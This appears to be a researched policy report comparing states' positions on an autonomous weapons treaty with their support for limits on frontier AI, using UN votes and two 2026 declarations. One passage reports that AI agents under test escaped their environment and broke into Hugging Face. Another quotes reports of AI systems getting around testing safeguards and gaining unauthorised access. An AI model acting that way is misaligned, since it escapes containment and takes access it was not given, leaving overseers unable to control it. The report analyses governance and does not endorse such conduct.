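# Do states that champion an autonomous weapons treaty also back limits on frontier AI?

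## What the two causes ask of governments

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2013. More than 120 of them now favour a treaty, and a smaller group that includes Austria, Costa Rica, Mexico and Sierra Leone has done most of the campaigning for one. A newer debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build these models, and some governments want limits on what those companies may build, train or release. People in both debates often use the phrase "human control", so one might expect the same governments to favour restrictions in both. Testing that expectation requires specifying what supporters of each cause want, because "support" can mean very different things in the two cases.

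### The weapons and the two-tier treaty

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, describes the basic worry in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that whoever switches on an autonomous weapon probably will not know who or what it will strike, or when and where.

The usual definitions of autonomous weapons describe what the weapon does, without reference to AI. Benjamin Perrin and Masoud Zamani, in the Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare* (2025), quote the working definition from the Geneva talks. It covers any combination of weapon and technology that can "identify and/or select, and engage a target" without a human user stepping in. A fairly crude sensor wired to a gun could qualify. AI matters because it makes the weapon harder to predict, and the ICRC singles out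 non-deterministic AI, which can respond differently to the same input.

Most treaty supporters, like the ICRC, want to ban only some autonomous weapons. The most widely supported design has two tiers. The first would prohibit weapons that pose an unacceptable risk of violating international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict. For the ICRC, that means unpredictable systems and systems that target people directly. The second would allow the rest, with limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of use. Under these rules, a ship's missile-defence system could probably stay in service, but a drone that picks out people to attack could not.

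Perrin and Zamani sort states into three camps. Israel, Russia and the United States hold that existing law is enough. Serbia and Kiribati want a total ban on systems that humans cannot control. A larger group, including Austria, the Netherlands, Norway, France and Germany, backs the two-tier approach.

Even within that last group, the content of the treaty is not settled. Moyes (2025), in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, points out that the draft rules then under discussion in Geneva did not prohibit autonomous weapons aimed at people. A state ready to negotiate on that draft was backing much less than the ICRC wants.

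### The CCW and its consensus rule

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 states parties. States adopted it in 1980 as a framework to which they could add protocols, each prohibiting or restricting a kind of weapon that causes unnecessary suffering or strikes indiscriminately. Treaty supporters often cite the protocol on blinding lasers, which outlawed those weapons before their use became widespread. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) notes that the most recent protocol dates from 2003 and attributes the lack of newer ones to the consensus rule. The parties decide only when nobody objects, so each has a veto in practice.

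Progress has been slow under this rule. The parties agreed in 2013 to convene a meeting of experts, and in 2016 they set up a standing Group of Governmental Experts (Blanchard and Goussac, *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025). In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles, which affirm that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The group could not agree on whether any of this should lead to a treaty.

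The Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, was supposed to settle that. A group of seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted twenty-five days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol at the end.

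The conference ended in the early hours of Saturday 21 November with a weaker mandate. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the parties gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, but put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. They kept Schialer's end date but not his commitment to a protocol. The United States had argued for voluntary norms. Russia had raised procedural objections and maintained that existing law already covers these weapons.

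The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the result "a significant step forward" in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree a clear negotiating mandate. Stop Killer Robots, the main civil society coalition for a treaty, had warned that a mandate with no specified outcome would be a waste of resources, and by that test the conference failed. The Swiss do have a point, though, because drafting an instrument goes further than the expert group's previous task, which Human Rights Watch (2026) describes as developing only "a set of elements of an instrument".

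Treaty supporters also have a way around the veto. Stop Killer Robots (2026) explains that under Article 8 of the convention, any state can propose negotiations on a new protocol. If a majority of the parties agree, which means 65 or more, a negotiating conference follows, and states outside the CCW can attend. At the November conference, the coalition counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument or at least open to negotiating one. That appears to be enough, but nobody has yet counted how many states would vote to bypass the United States and Russia, which is a much bigger commitment than speaking in favour of a treaty.

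### Supporters, opponents and champions

The standard tally of national positions comes from Automated Decision Research, the monitoring and research team of Stop Killer Robots. *The Political Landscape* (2025), a Future of Life Institute guide, reports the team's April 2025 count as 129 countries for a legally binding instrument, 12 against and 54 undecided. *Twelve Countries Say No to Banning Autonomous Weapons* (Fleck, 2026) gives a newer count from January 2026, with 127 for, 12 against and 53 without a clear stance. The first count covers 195 countries and the second 192, so the apparent loss of two supporters may only reflect a change in the list.

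The same twelve states are opponents in both: Australia, Belarus, Estonia, India, Israel, Japan, North Korea, Poland, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Israel cites operational advantages. India considers a treaty premature and worries about a widening "technology gap" between states, a concern as much about development as about weapons. China is not on the list and has said it hopes that, once states agree on a definition, they will negotiate a binding instrument to limit fully autonomous weapons.

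A campaign group compiled these numbers, and it has an obvious interest in a high total. More importantly, a for-or-against tally oversimplifies states' positions. Blanchard and Goussac interviewed officials from every UN regional group and found that states weigh many options but rarely voice those nuances in the formal debate. Other measures give quite different totals, and roughly speaking, more governments back the steps that commit them to less. In September 2025, 42 states declared the Geneva draft ready for negotiation. According to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), the number ready to negotiate on the draft rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week of talks in 2026, after a group of African states joined. In October 2026, 163 states voted for a General Assembly committee resolution in favour of negotiations.

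That is a good reason to separate treaty supporters, meaning the states that Automated Decision Research counts as favouring a binding instrument, from treaty champions, the supporters that have also led. Leading means hosting a conference, sponsoring a resolution or organising a joint statement. The bar has to sit above simple co-sponsorship, since 43 states co-sponsored the resolution that Austria tabled in 2023, according to the ICRC. Further evidence of leadership comes from joint papers that small groups of states submitted to the Geneva talks in June 2021, which Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Areas of Alignment* (2021) cites. (IHRC is Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic.)

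| Champion | What it led or helped to lead | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Austria | First General Assembly resolution on the subject, 2023; Vienna conference, 2024; seven-state proposal, 2026 | *The Political Landscape*; JURIST |
| Costa Rica | Joint paper with five other states, 2021; conference of over 30 countries in Belén, February 2023 | Human Rights Watch and IHRC; *The Political Landscape* |
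| Mexico | Joint paper with Brazil and Chile, 2021; seven-state proposal, 2026 | Human Rights Watch and IHRC; JURIST |
| Sierra Leone | Statement for eleven states, 2021; conference of West African states in Freetown, April 2024 | *The Political Landscape* |
| Philippines | Manila meeting of 26 Indo-Pacific states, 2023 | *The Political Landscape* |
| Brazil | Statement of 42 states, September 2025; seven-state proposal, 2026 | Moyes; JURIST |

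Belgium, Ireland, New Zealand and Panama also qualify through the seven-state proposal, though their records are thinner. The conferences in Belén and Freetown each ended in a communiqué that committed a whole region to a binding instrument, so many supporters in Latin America and West Africa hold their position partly as members of a bloc.

### Frontier AI and loss of control

Frontier AI is defined by capability. The same model may write software, translate a contract and plan a cyberattack, and a model that counts as frontier this year will not be frontier for long. One danger governments raise is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Governments addressed frontier AI directly in two statements in the autumn of 2026, the Call for Control that Norway and Finland opened in September and the Paris Declaration of November.

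An incident from July 2026 comes up repeatedly in these discussions. AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, running code and using other software.) Governments cite the incident as a concrete example of what had been an abstract worry. It shows that containment failed at a leading developer. It is less clear whether this was a full loss of control, because escaping a test environment does not by itself show that nobody could stop the agents. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not have applied, since the incident involved no armed force.

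### Two different objects

That last point largely explains why a state that supports one cause may not support the other. A government that joins a weapons treaty accepts rules for its own armed forces, and it can do so whether or not the United States joins. Such a treaty may still be worth having without the major powers, as the landmine treaty's supporters would argue. A frontier AI limit restricts development by companies, most of them in the United States and China. Sierra Leone has no frontier developer to restrain, so if it endorsed a cap on training, it would be asking the US and Chinese governments to act. An agreement without those two would restrict almost nobody.

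The two causes also require states to give up different things, because frontier models have many civilian uses and autonomous weapons have none. A government that hopes to use a frontier model in clinics or schools may see a limit as a barrier to access.

The contrast is imperfect. Costa Rica has no army, so for it the weapons treaty is also mostly about restraining others. Both causes also began with warnings about technology that barely existed. Blanchard and Goussac note that the calls for action on autonomous weapons between 2010 and 2013 rested on predictions, and suggest that the lack of public outrage may explain the slow response.

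The two causes have some overlap in substance. Perrin and Zamani report that the Netherlands calls a weapon inherently unpredictable if it can change its task or goal without human approval. On this view, a treaty should also prohibit designing and developing such systems. Apart from its focus on weapons, this position is close to a description of loss of control, combined with a restriction on development. A government that reasons this way about weapons would need to extend its reasoning only slightly to support limits on frontier AI. Most of the weapons debate, however, concerns human judgement over particular attacks, which has no obvious counterpart in the training of a language model.

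### A scale of support

Governments say a great many things about AI, most of them mild. Four steps, from weakest to strongest, make their statements comparable.

1. **Naming the risk.** A government acknowledges that frontier AI could do serious harm and makes no specific demand. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.
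2. **Asking for testing and disclosure.** Developers should evaluate their models and share what they find. The Bletchley signatories reached this step too, with their call for "increased transparency by private actors developing frontier AI capabilities".
3. **Asking for binding rules or an international institution.** China did so in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which supported UN discussions to "establish an international institution to govern AI".
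4. **Asking for a prohibition, cap or pause.** Some models should not exist, or training should stop at some level, or work should halt for a time. Fiji's position on weapons, as *The Political Landscape* quotes it, has the right form: "the immediate start of negotiations for a legally binding instrument to prohibit autonomous weapons". A frontier AI sentence on this step would name a class of models where Fiji names weapons.

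A statement counts at the highest step it reaches. Requests for capacity-building (help with the skills, computing power, data and institutions that a country needs to use and govern AI) are outside the scale because they don't restrict developers. The third step is the hardest to interpret, because an institution "to govern AI" could license training runs or share out computing power, and governments often don't say which they mean. A demand on this step counts as a frontier AI limit only if the rules would restrict what developers may build, train or release.

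On weapons, every treaty supporter has reached at least the third step, because the list includes only states that favour a binding instrument. Those that back the two-tier treaty reach the fourth, because its first tier is a prohibition. A treaty champion would have to ask for binding restrictions on frontier developers for its support to carry over in full. A state that warns about loss of control in a speech and then moves on to the digital divide is still at the first step.

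## Votes in the UN General Assembly

The General Assembly has 193 members with one vote each. In a recorded vote, every delegation votes yes or no, abstains, or stays away. Because they all respond to the same question, the record is closer to a survey of governments than speeches are. But a vote commits a government to little, since the Assembly's resolutions are recommendations. Most of the drafts discussed here are voted on twice, first in a committee open to all members and some weeks later in the full Assembly, known as the plenary. Disarmament drafts go to the First Committee and economic development drafts to the Second.

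### Four votes on autonomous weapons

The First Committee has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023. The tallies below list votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order. The names of states for 2023 come from a United Nations summary of the committee vote, and those for the other two years come from the plenary.

| Year | First Committee | Plenary | Against | Abstaining |
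| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152 for | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia | China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | 15 states |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |

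The later committee figures are from Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The 2024 plenary figures are from Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban 'Killer Robots'* (2025), and the 2025 plenary figures are from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

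*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, from Stop Killer Robots, reports 163 yes votes in the committee's October 2026 vote. Support is roughly flat compared with the earlier committee votes of 164, 161 and 156. Plenary totals varied more. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a short online post, reports a rise from 152 yes votes in 2023 to 166 in 2024, while committee support fell by three between the same two years. The 2024 total rose from 161 in committee to 166 in plenary because of late yes votes from Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada. Swings of this size probably reflect which delegations were present more than changes in policy.

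The requests have become stronger over the four years. In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to gather governments' views in a report. In 2024 it set up talks in New York, which 96 countries attended in May 2025. In 2025 it called on the CCW parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", and the 2026 text favoured negotiations. Support held steady as the requests grew, which is some comfort to treaty supporters. But none of these resolutions required a government to accept a rule for its own forces. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) used a stricter measure, readiness to negotiate on the Geneva draft, and counted fewer than half as many states as had voted for the resolutions.

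Several states changed position between 2023 and 2025. North Korea abstained in 2023 and has voted no since, and Israel moved from abstaining to voting no by 2025. The United States either voted yes or did not vote on the first resolution, did not oppose the second, and voted no on the third. India, Mali and Niger voted no in 2023, but in December 2025 each either voted yes or did not vote. Russia and Belarus were the only states to vote no in all three years. China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained in both 2023 and 2025.

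Sponsorship is more selective than voting. The United Nations' draft *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) started with 21 sponsors, and Austria had 30 co-sponsors by the committee vote. The original 21 include nine of the ten treaty champions, all but Panama. This overlap is partly a matter of definition, since sponsoring resolutions is part of what makes a state a champion. The other twelve are a varied group that includes Cuba, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Switzerland and Venezuela.

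So many states voted yes that a yes vote does not identify even the treaty's supporters. If 164 states voted yes in December 2025, at least 35 of them were not among the 129 treaty supporters that Automated Decision Research had counted that April. Of the twelve states that the group counts as against a treaty, five voted no and Poland abstained. The other six (Australia, Estonia, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom) did neither, so most of them probably voted yes, though one or two may have been absent. It seems that a government can reject a treaty and still find this resolution harmless.

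### The Assembly's texts on AI

Five other texts address AI more broadly. The last column of this table uses the four-step scale, which measures what governments ask of frontier AI developers.

| Text | How states decided | Military or civilian | Place on the scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI (78/265), March 2024 | Consensus | Civilian | Second step at most, and for AI in general |
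| Military AI (80/58), December 2025 | Vote, 167–5–5 | Military | Off the scale |
| AI in nuclear command and control, December 2025 | Vote, 118–9–44 | Military | Off the scale, though strict about one use |
| Appointment of the Scientific Panel, February 2026 | Vote | Civilian | First step at most |
| Russian draft on AI governance, November 2026 | Committee vote, 79–57, with 42 or 47 abstaining | Civilian | Off the scale |

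The United States led the negotiation of resolution 78/265, the Assembly's first on AI, and more than 120 states co-sponsored it. The resolution focuses mainly on sustainable development. It calls on governments to help poorer countries gain access to AI and to encourage systems that are safe and respect human rights. It comes closest to supporting limits on frontier AI when it encourages transparency and measures to prevent and mitigate risks before systems are deployed. But it covers all AI systems, and as *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024) notes, it creates no rules and starts no process towards a binding agreement.

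After the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265 without a vote, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, then the US ambassador, said that all 193 members had "spoken in one voice". Adoption by consensus makes it hard to compare states, because it shows only that no delegation objected strongly enough to force a vote. Austria and Russia disagree about almost everything in the weapons debate, yet neither asked for a vote on 78/265. The record does not distinguish governments that thought the text too weak from those that thought it strong enough. The same is true of the Chinese-led resolution on capacity-building (78/311), which the Assembly also adopted without a vote that July.

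The General Assembly voted on the military AI resolution in December 2025, with 167 states in favour. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted no, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the United States had supported the first version of this text in 2024, so it reversed its position on military AI as well as on autonomous weapons. The resolution called for very little. The Assembly arranged informal exchanges in Geneva on the opportunities and challenges of military AI, and states met there for three days in June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls the meeting the first of its kind under UN auspices. Because so many states voted in favour, this vote is no more useful than the weapons votes for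 distinguishing between governments.

Mexico proposed the much stricter text on nuclear weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. In it, the Assembly "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications, including systems that integrate AI, for as long as nuclear weapons exist. Leaders use these systems to receive warnings and send launch orders. The wording would rank near the top of the scale if its subject were frontier AI, because it effectively prohibits handing those systems over to a machine. But it restricts what nuclear-armed governments may do with AI, so a developer could comply fully and still train any model it liked.

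The fourth text, adopted in February 2026, appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the Assembly had created the year before. The United States objected. Ukraine abstained because the list included Andrei Neznamov, a Russian specialist in AI regulation, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Roll calls can therefore mislead, since Ukraine's abstention did not reflect doubt about studying AI risk. A yes vote supported expert assessment of AI, which a state could favor whether it wanted strict limits or none at all.

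### How the champions voted on the contested texts

The nuclear command vote should show whether the champions' concern about human control extends to AI, because 53 states declined to support that text. None of the ten champions voted against it. The nine states that did were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

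The absence of no votes among the ten states is weak evidence. Only nine of the 193 members voted no, and ten states drawn at random would include none of them about 60% of the time. The split between the 118 states in favour and the 44 that abstained is more informative. Mexico, as the proposer, presumably voted in favour, but a full comparison would need the roll call for the other nine of these ten states.

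Nuclear politics also seems to explain this vote better than views about AI do. Six of the nine states that voted no have nuclear weapons, counting Israel, which does not acknowledge its arsenal. France backs the two-tier approach to autonomous weapons and neither opposed nor abstained on that day's resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI, but it voted no when the subject was its own nuclear command. In a vote the same day on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 119 states were in favour, one more than supported Mexico's text. The two groups need not contain the same states, but their similar size suggests that champions of an autonomous weapons treaty may have voted for human control of nuclear weapons simply because they oppose nuclear weapons.

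The Russian draft of November 2026 divided the champions openly. It concerned civilian AI only, and it expressed support for the Scientific Panel and for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the annual UN meeting that accompanies it. The Second Committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions and Russian outlets give 42. (EconoTimes also reports 47 abstentions on a trade resolution approved at around the same time, so a number may have slipped from one vote to the other.)

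Russia presented the draft as a development measure. An article by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ (RAPSI), *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), lists technology transfer, digital sovereignty and the digital divide among the draft's themes. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, complained that some states had opposed the draft's priority for developing countries and its concern about technology concentrated in a few companies and countries. That concern applies to frontier developers, but the proposed remedy is to spread the technology, and none of the reported provisions would restrict what a company may train.

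Brazil and Mexico, both champions, voted in favour. *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял российский проект резолюции по искусственному интеллекту*, a report by the Moscow radio station Говорит Москва, lists Brazil among the supporters, along with China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar. Mexico also asked states to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. Ireland objected on behalf of the European Union, which includes Austria and Belgium, and Canada objected for itself, Australia and New Zealand. Six champions had a known position, two in favour and four on the objecting side. Among all states that voted yes or no, 58 per cent voted yes, but six champions are too few for the difference to mean much, and these six sided with their usual partners.

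The objections had little to do with how tightly to control AI. Ireland argued that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before talks there had begun. Canada called its concerns mainly procedural. The United States said the text favoured particular technologies. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured funding for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the next global dialogue. Norway voted no two months after it had opened the Call for Control with Finland, so a no vote here clearly did not signal indifference to frontier AI.

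The newspaper Коммерсантъ (Kommersant), in *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), names Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as Russia's co-sponsors in asking for a larger UN role in civilian AI. Yet Russia, Belarus and North Korea had all voted against the autonomous weapons resolution a year earlier, and Nicaragua had abstained. Support for "AI governance" at the UN can evidently come from governments that want no new limits on AI in their own arsenals, so it should not be counted as support for a limit on frontier AI.

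### No vote on a frontier AI limit

The Assembly appears never to have voted on a limit on frontier AI. Its first resolution on AI was 78/265, adopted in March 2024, so any such vote would have come later. The main texts since then deal with capacity-building, military uses and the new UN bodies. A minor paragraph on limits may have gone unnoticed, but a draft to cap or license the training of frontier models would almost certainly have caused a public dispute with the United States.

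Most governments have not had to take a position on limits on frontier AI, so it would be wrong to conclude that they oppose them. Support for the latest autonomous weapons resolution does not mean that a state would vote for a training cap, since at least some of the 163 states that backed the resolution don't want a weapons treaty.

The history of the weapons issue suggests that an Assembly resolution on frontier AI could take years. Talks on autonomous weapons under the CCW began in 2014, according to Human Rights Watch, and the Assembly adopted its first resolution on these weapons nine years later, after the consensus rule had blocked progress. By November 2026, only three years had passed since the Bletchley Declaration. In 2025 the drafts on autonomous weapons and nuclear command were dated 14 and 16 October. On a similar timetable, a state inspired by the Call for Control of 21 September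 2026 would also have had under four weeks to write a text and find sponsors.

The lack of a vote on limiting frontier AI is still weak evidence that the champions consider it less urgent than limiting autonomous weapons. Any member can table a draft, and in 2025 Mexico, which has no nuclear weapons, won 118 votes for a demand on the nuclear powers despite opposition from four permanent members of the Security Council. The champions know this procedure well, but they have so far focused their efforts in the Assembly on weapons. Perhaps they judged that a vote on frontier AI would fail, or that it would interfere with the panel and the dialogue, which was roughly the European Union's objection to the Russian draft.

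## Who signed the frontier AI statements of 2026

The General Assembly has not voted on limits to frontier AI, so the closest available evidence of states' positions is which leaders signed two statements in the autumn of 2026. Signing takes more initiative than voting for a resolution that 160 other states support, so a signature should be stronger evidence of a state's position than a vote. Both lists of signatories are short, though, and who appears on them depends heavily on whom the organisers approached.

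### What the Call for Control asks for

Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, compared AI companies with arms makers on 16 September in an interview with the news agency NTB, which Digi.no published as *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). He said that if three heads of defence companies had announced they were losing control of their products, governments would have stepped in. Five days later, he and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, opened the Call for Control.

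The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) fits on a page. It mentions AI systems that got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, probably in part a reference to the Hugging Face incident, and then lists three requests.

The first is addressed to companies, which should develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks. This is the second step on the four-step scale, testing and disclosure. The word "mandatory" brings it closer to the third, because a test required by law is a binding rule. But the sentence only calls on companies to adopt the testing and doesn't specify who would make it compulsory. It also sets no pass mark and no consequence for a model that does badly, so even compulsory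 testing would not yet be a frontier AI limit.

The second request is for governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. This also falls on the second step of the scale. The same sentence includes a request to ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation, but that is capacity-building, which the scale doesn't cover.

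The third request, which goes furthest, is for UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". An institution belongs on the third step, though "explore" is weak diplomatic language. A body with powers of verification might one day police a limit on training, but under this text it would respond to a dangerous new capability by convening states.

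Some readers in Norway may have thought the Call was stronger than it is. *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026), an article for the broadcaster NRK, includes a summary credited to NTB in which the institution summons states that cross the limits it has set, which would be a form of enforcement. The English text contains capability levels for models but no limits on states.

The Call as a whole therefore reaches the third step in a weak form and asks for no cap or pause. Støre went a little further in the launch announcement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), saying that the most advanced models must be developed at a speed that lets people keep control of the process. Taken literally, that means slowing down if people start to lose control, but the text the leaders signed includes no such requirement.

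Malcolm Langford, a law professor at the University of Oslo, told Eriksen that the Call contained no obligations and no possible sanctions, and was a promise to want to make rules rather than the rules themselves. That is fair, but much the same is true of the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons. Treaty supporters, though, have at least said they want the eventual rules to be binding.

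### What the Paris signatories promised

The Paris Declaration followed seven weeks later, on 9 November, after a meeting of leaders and company executives. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has the text and both lists of signatories, and the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has the same text under another title. The declaration refers to the Call for Control as part of the groundwork, but its signatories make commitments of their own instead of calling on others.

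Under the first commitment, governments, researchers and developers will set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The text lists loss of control among those risks, along with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. These measures are all on the second step.

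The second commitment, on responsibility, is harder to place. The signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", which resembles the third step, but the requirements depend entirely on what each authority has established. A country with no standards for frontier models has nothing to comply with, and the declaration does not oblige anyone to write them. Governments also recognise that the law should settle who is accountable for large-scale damage, without specifying how.

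Developers also promise mechanisms to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". This is the closest either statement comes to a pause. It requires a company to be able to stop a training run but, unlike a cap, lets the company decide whether to stop.

The third commitment covers early warning. Companies and governments should share timely information about serious cyber and control incidents, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. This commitment also belongs on the second step. The whole declaration seems to belong there, except possibly the clause on national standards.

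The declaration has one advantage over the Call because some of the companies it concerns signed it: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer. The French safety group CeSIA said the text lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

A signature on either statement shows that a government takes frontier AI risk seriously enough to put its leader's name to testing and disclosure, but not that it supports a limit on frontier AI. Even if many treaty supporters turned out to have signed, they would still have backed less on frontier AI than they ask for on weapons.

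### The signatories by position on a weapons treaty

The Call opened with 22 signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission; Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries, perhaps because of the second Finnish name. Austria, France, Luxembourg and Romania reportedly joined by 24 September, although Eriksen was still using the launch list on 28 September. The figures below are given with and without these four countries.

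*The Political Landscape* names all twelve opponents of a weapons treaty but only some of the 129 supporters. For some signatories, the public sources used here therefore show only that they are not opponents. The table lists these signatories in a separate row.

| Position on a weapons treaty | Signed the Call at its launch | Reportedly joined the Call by 24 September | Signed the Paris Declaration |
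| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Champion | Ireland | Austria | Sierra Leone |
| Supporter | Germany, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Netherlands, Norway, South Africa | None | Netherlands, Norway |
| Undeclared | Canada, Türkiye | France | Canada, France |
| Opponent | Australia, Estonia | None | Japan, United Kingdom |
| Supporter or undeclared | Bahrain, Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, Spain, United Arab Emirates | Luxembourg, Romania | Bahrain, Finland |

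Some of these placements are judgement calls. Norway told the Geneva talks that it strongly believed in the two-tier approach, and took note of the UN Secretary-General's call for a binding instrument by 2026. This only implies agreement, but it seems enough. The Dutch government told its parliament in 2022 that it wanted a CCW protocol. Germany's placement is based on its support for the two-tier design and on an earlier government's 2021 coalition agreement. Kazakhstan was an original sponsor of the 2025 General Assembly resolution. South Africa warned in 2021 against an instrument "of a political nature only". Kenya's placement is less certain because it depends on a 2018 statement by the African Group, which speaks for all 54 African states at the UN.

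France is the hardest state to classify. A state counts as a supporter only if it wants a binding instrument, and France backs the two-tier approach but said in 2023 that it was ready to negotiate without defining what kind of instrument would result. Canada has not officially declared a position, according to *The Political Landscape*, despite a 2019 instruction from its then prime minister to promote a ban. Türkiye has called weapons without meaningful human control undesirable, but it abstained on the General Assembly resolutions in 2023 and 2025.

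Bahrain, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, and Indonesia called for a binding instrument on the movement's behalf in 2019. Automated Decision Research evidently does not count states as supporters on the basis of membership alone. India, Belarus and North Korea are also members, but they oppose such an instrument. The movement has around 120 members, so counting the rest as supporters would fill nearly all of the 129 places on the list, which also includes Austria, Brazil, Costa Rica, Ireland, Mexico and many other non-members.

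### What the numbers show

The next table compares the signatories with all 195 states in the April 2025 count. Supporters include champions. The low end of each range counts every state in the unsettled row as undeclared, and the high end counts them all as supporters. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) puts the number of supporters at 130 as of August 2026, but using that figure would barely change the results.

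| Measure | Call at launch (20 states) | Call with the four later names (24) | Paris Declaration (9) | Either statement (27) | All states (195) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supporters among signatories | 35–80% | 33–79% | 33–56% | 33–74% | 66% |
| Champions among signatories | 5% | 8% | 11% | 11% | 5% |
| Opponents among signatories | 10% | 8% | 22% | 15% | 6% |
| Share of all 129 supporters that signed | 5–12% | 6–15% | 2–4% | 7–16% | |
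| Share of the 10 champions that signed | 10% | 20% | 10% | 30% | |
| Share of the 12 opponents that signed | 17% | 17% | 17% | 33% | |
| Share of all states that signed | 10% | 12% | 5% | 14% | |

The first row is the obvious test, but it is largely inconclusive. If supporting a weapons treaty made a government more likely to sign the Call, supporters would make up clearly more than 66 per cent of the signatories, the world average. Between 7 and 16 of the 20 launch states were supporters. Six of the nine unsettled states would have to be supporters to match the world average, which is possible. There may be a modest relationship in either direction, but not one so strong that nearly all the signatories are supporters.

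The Paris figures look more decisive, since even the high estimate of 56 per cent is below the world average, but this depends on how France is classified. With nine signatories, each state accounts for 11 percentage points, so counting France as a supporter would raise the high estimate to 67 per cent.

At most 12 per cent of treaty supporters joined the Call at its launch, compared with 10 per cent of all states. As far as one can tell, supporters signed at roughly the same rate as other states, and most governments of every kind did not sign. The low share among supporters is weak evidence against the idea that support carries over, because with 20 signatories and 129 supporters it could not have exceeded 16 per cent.

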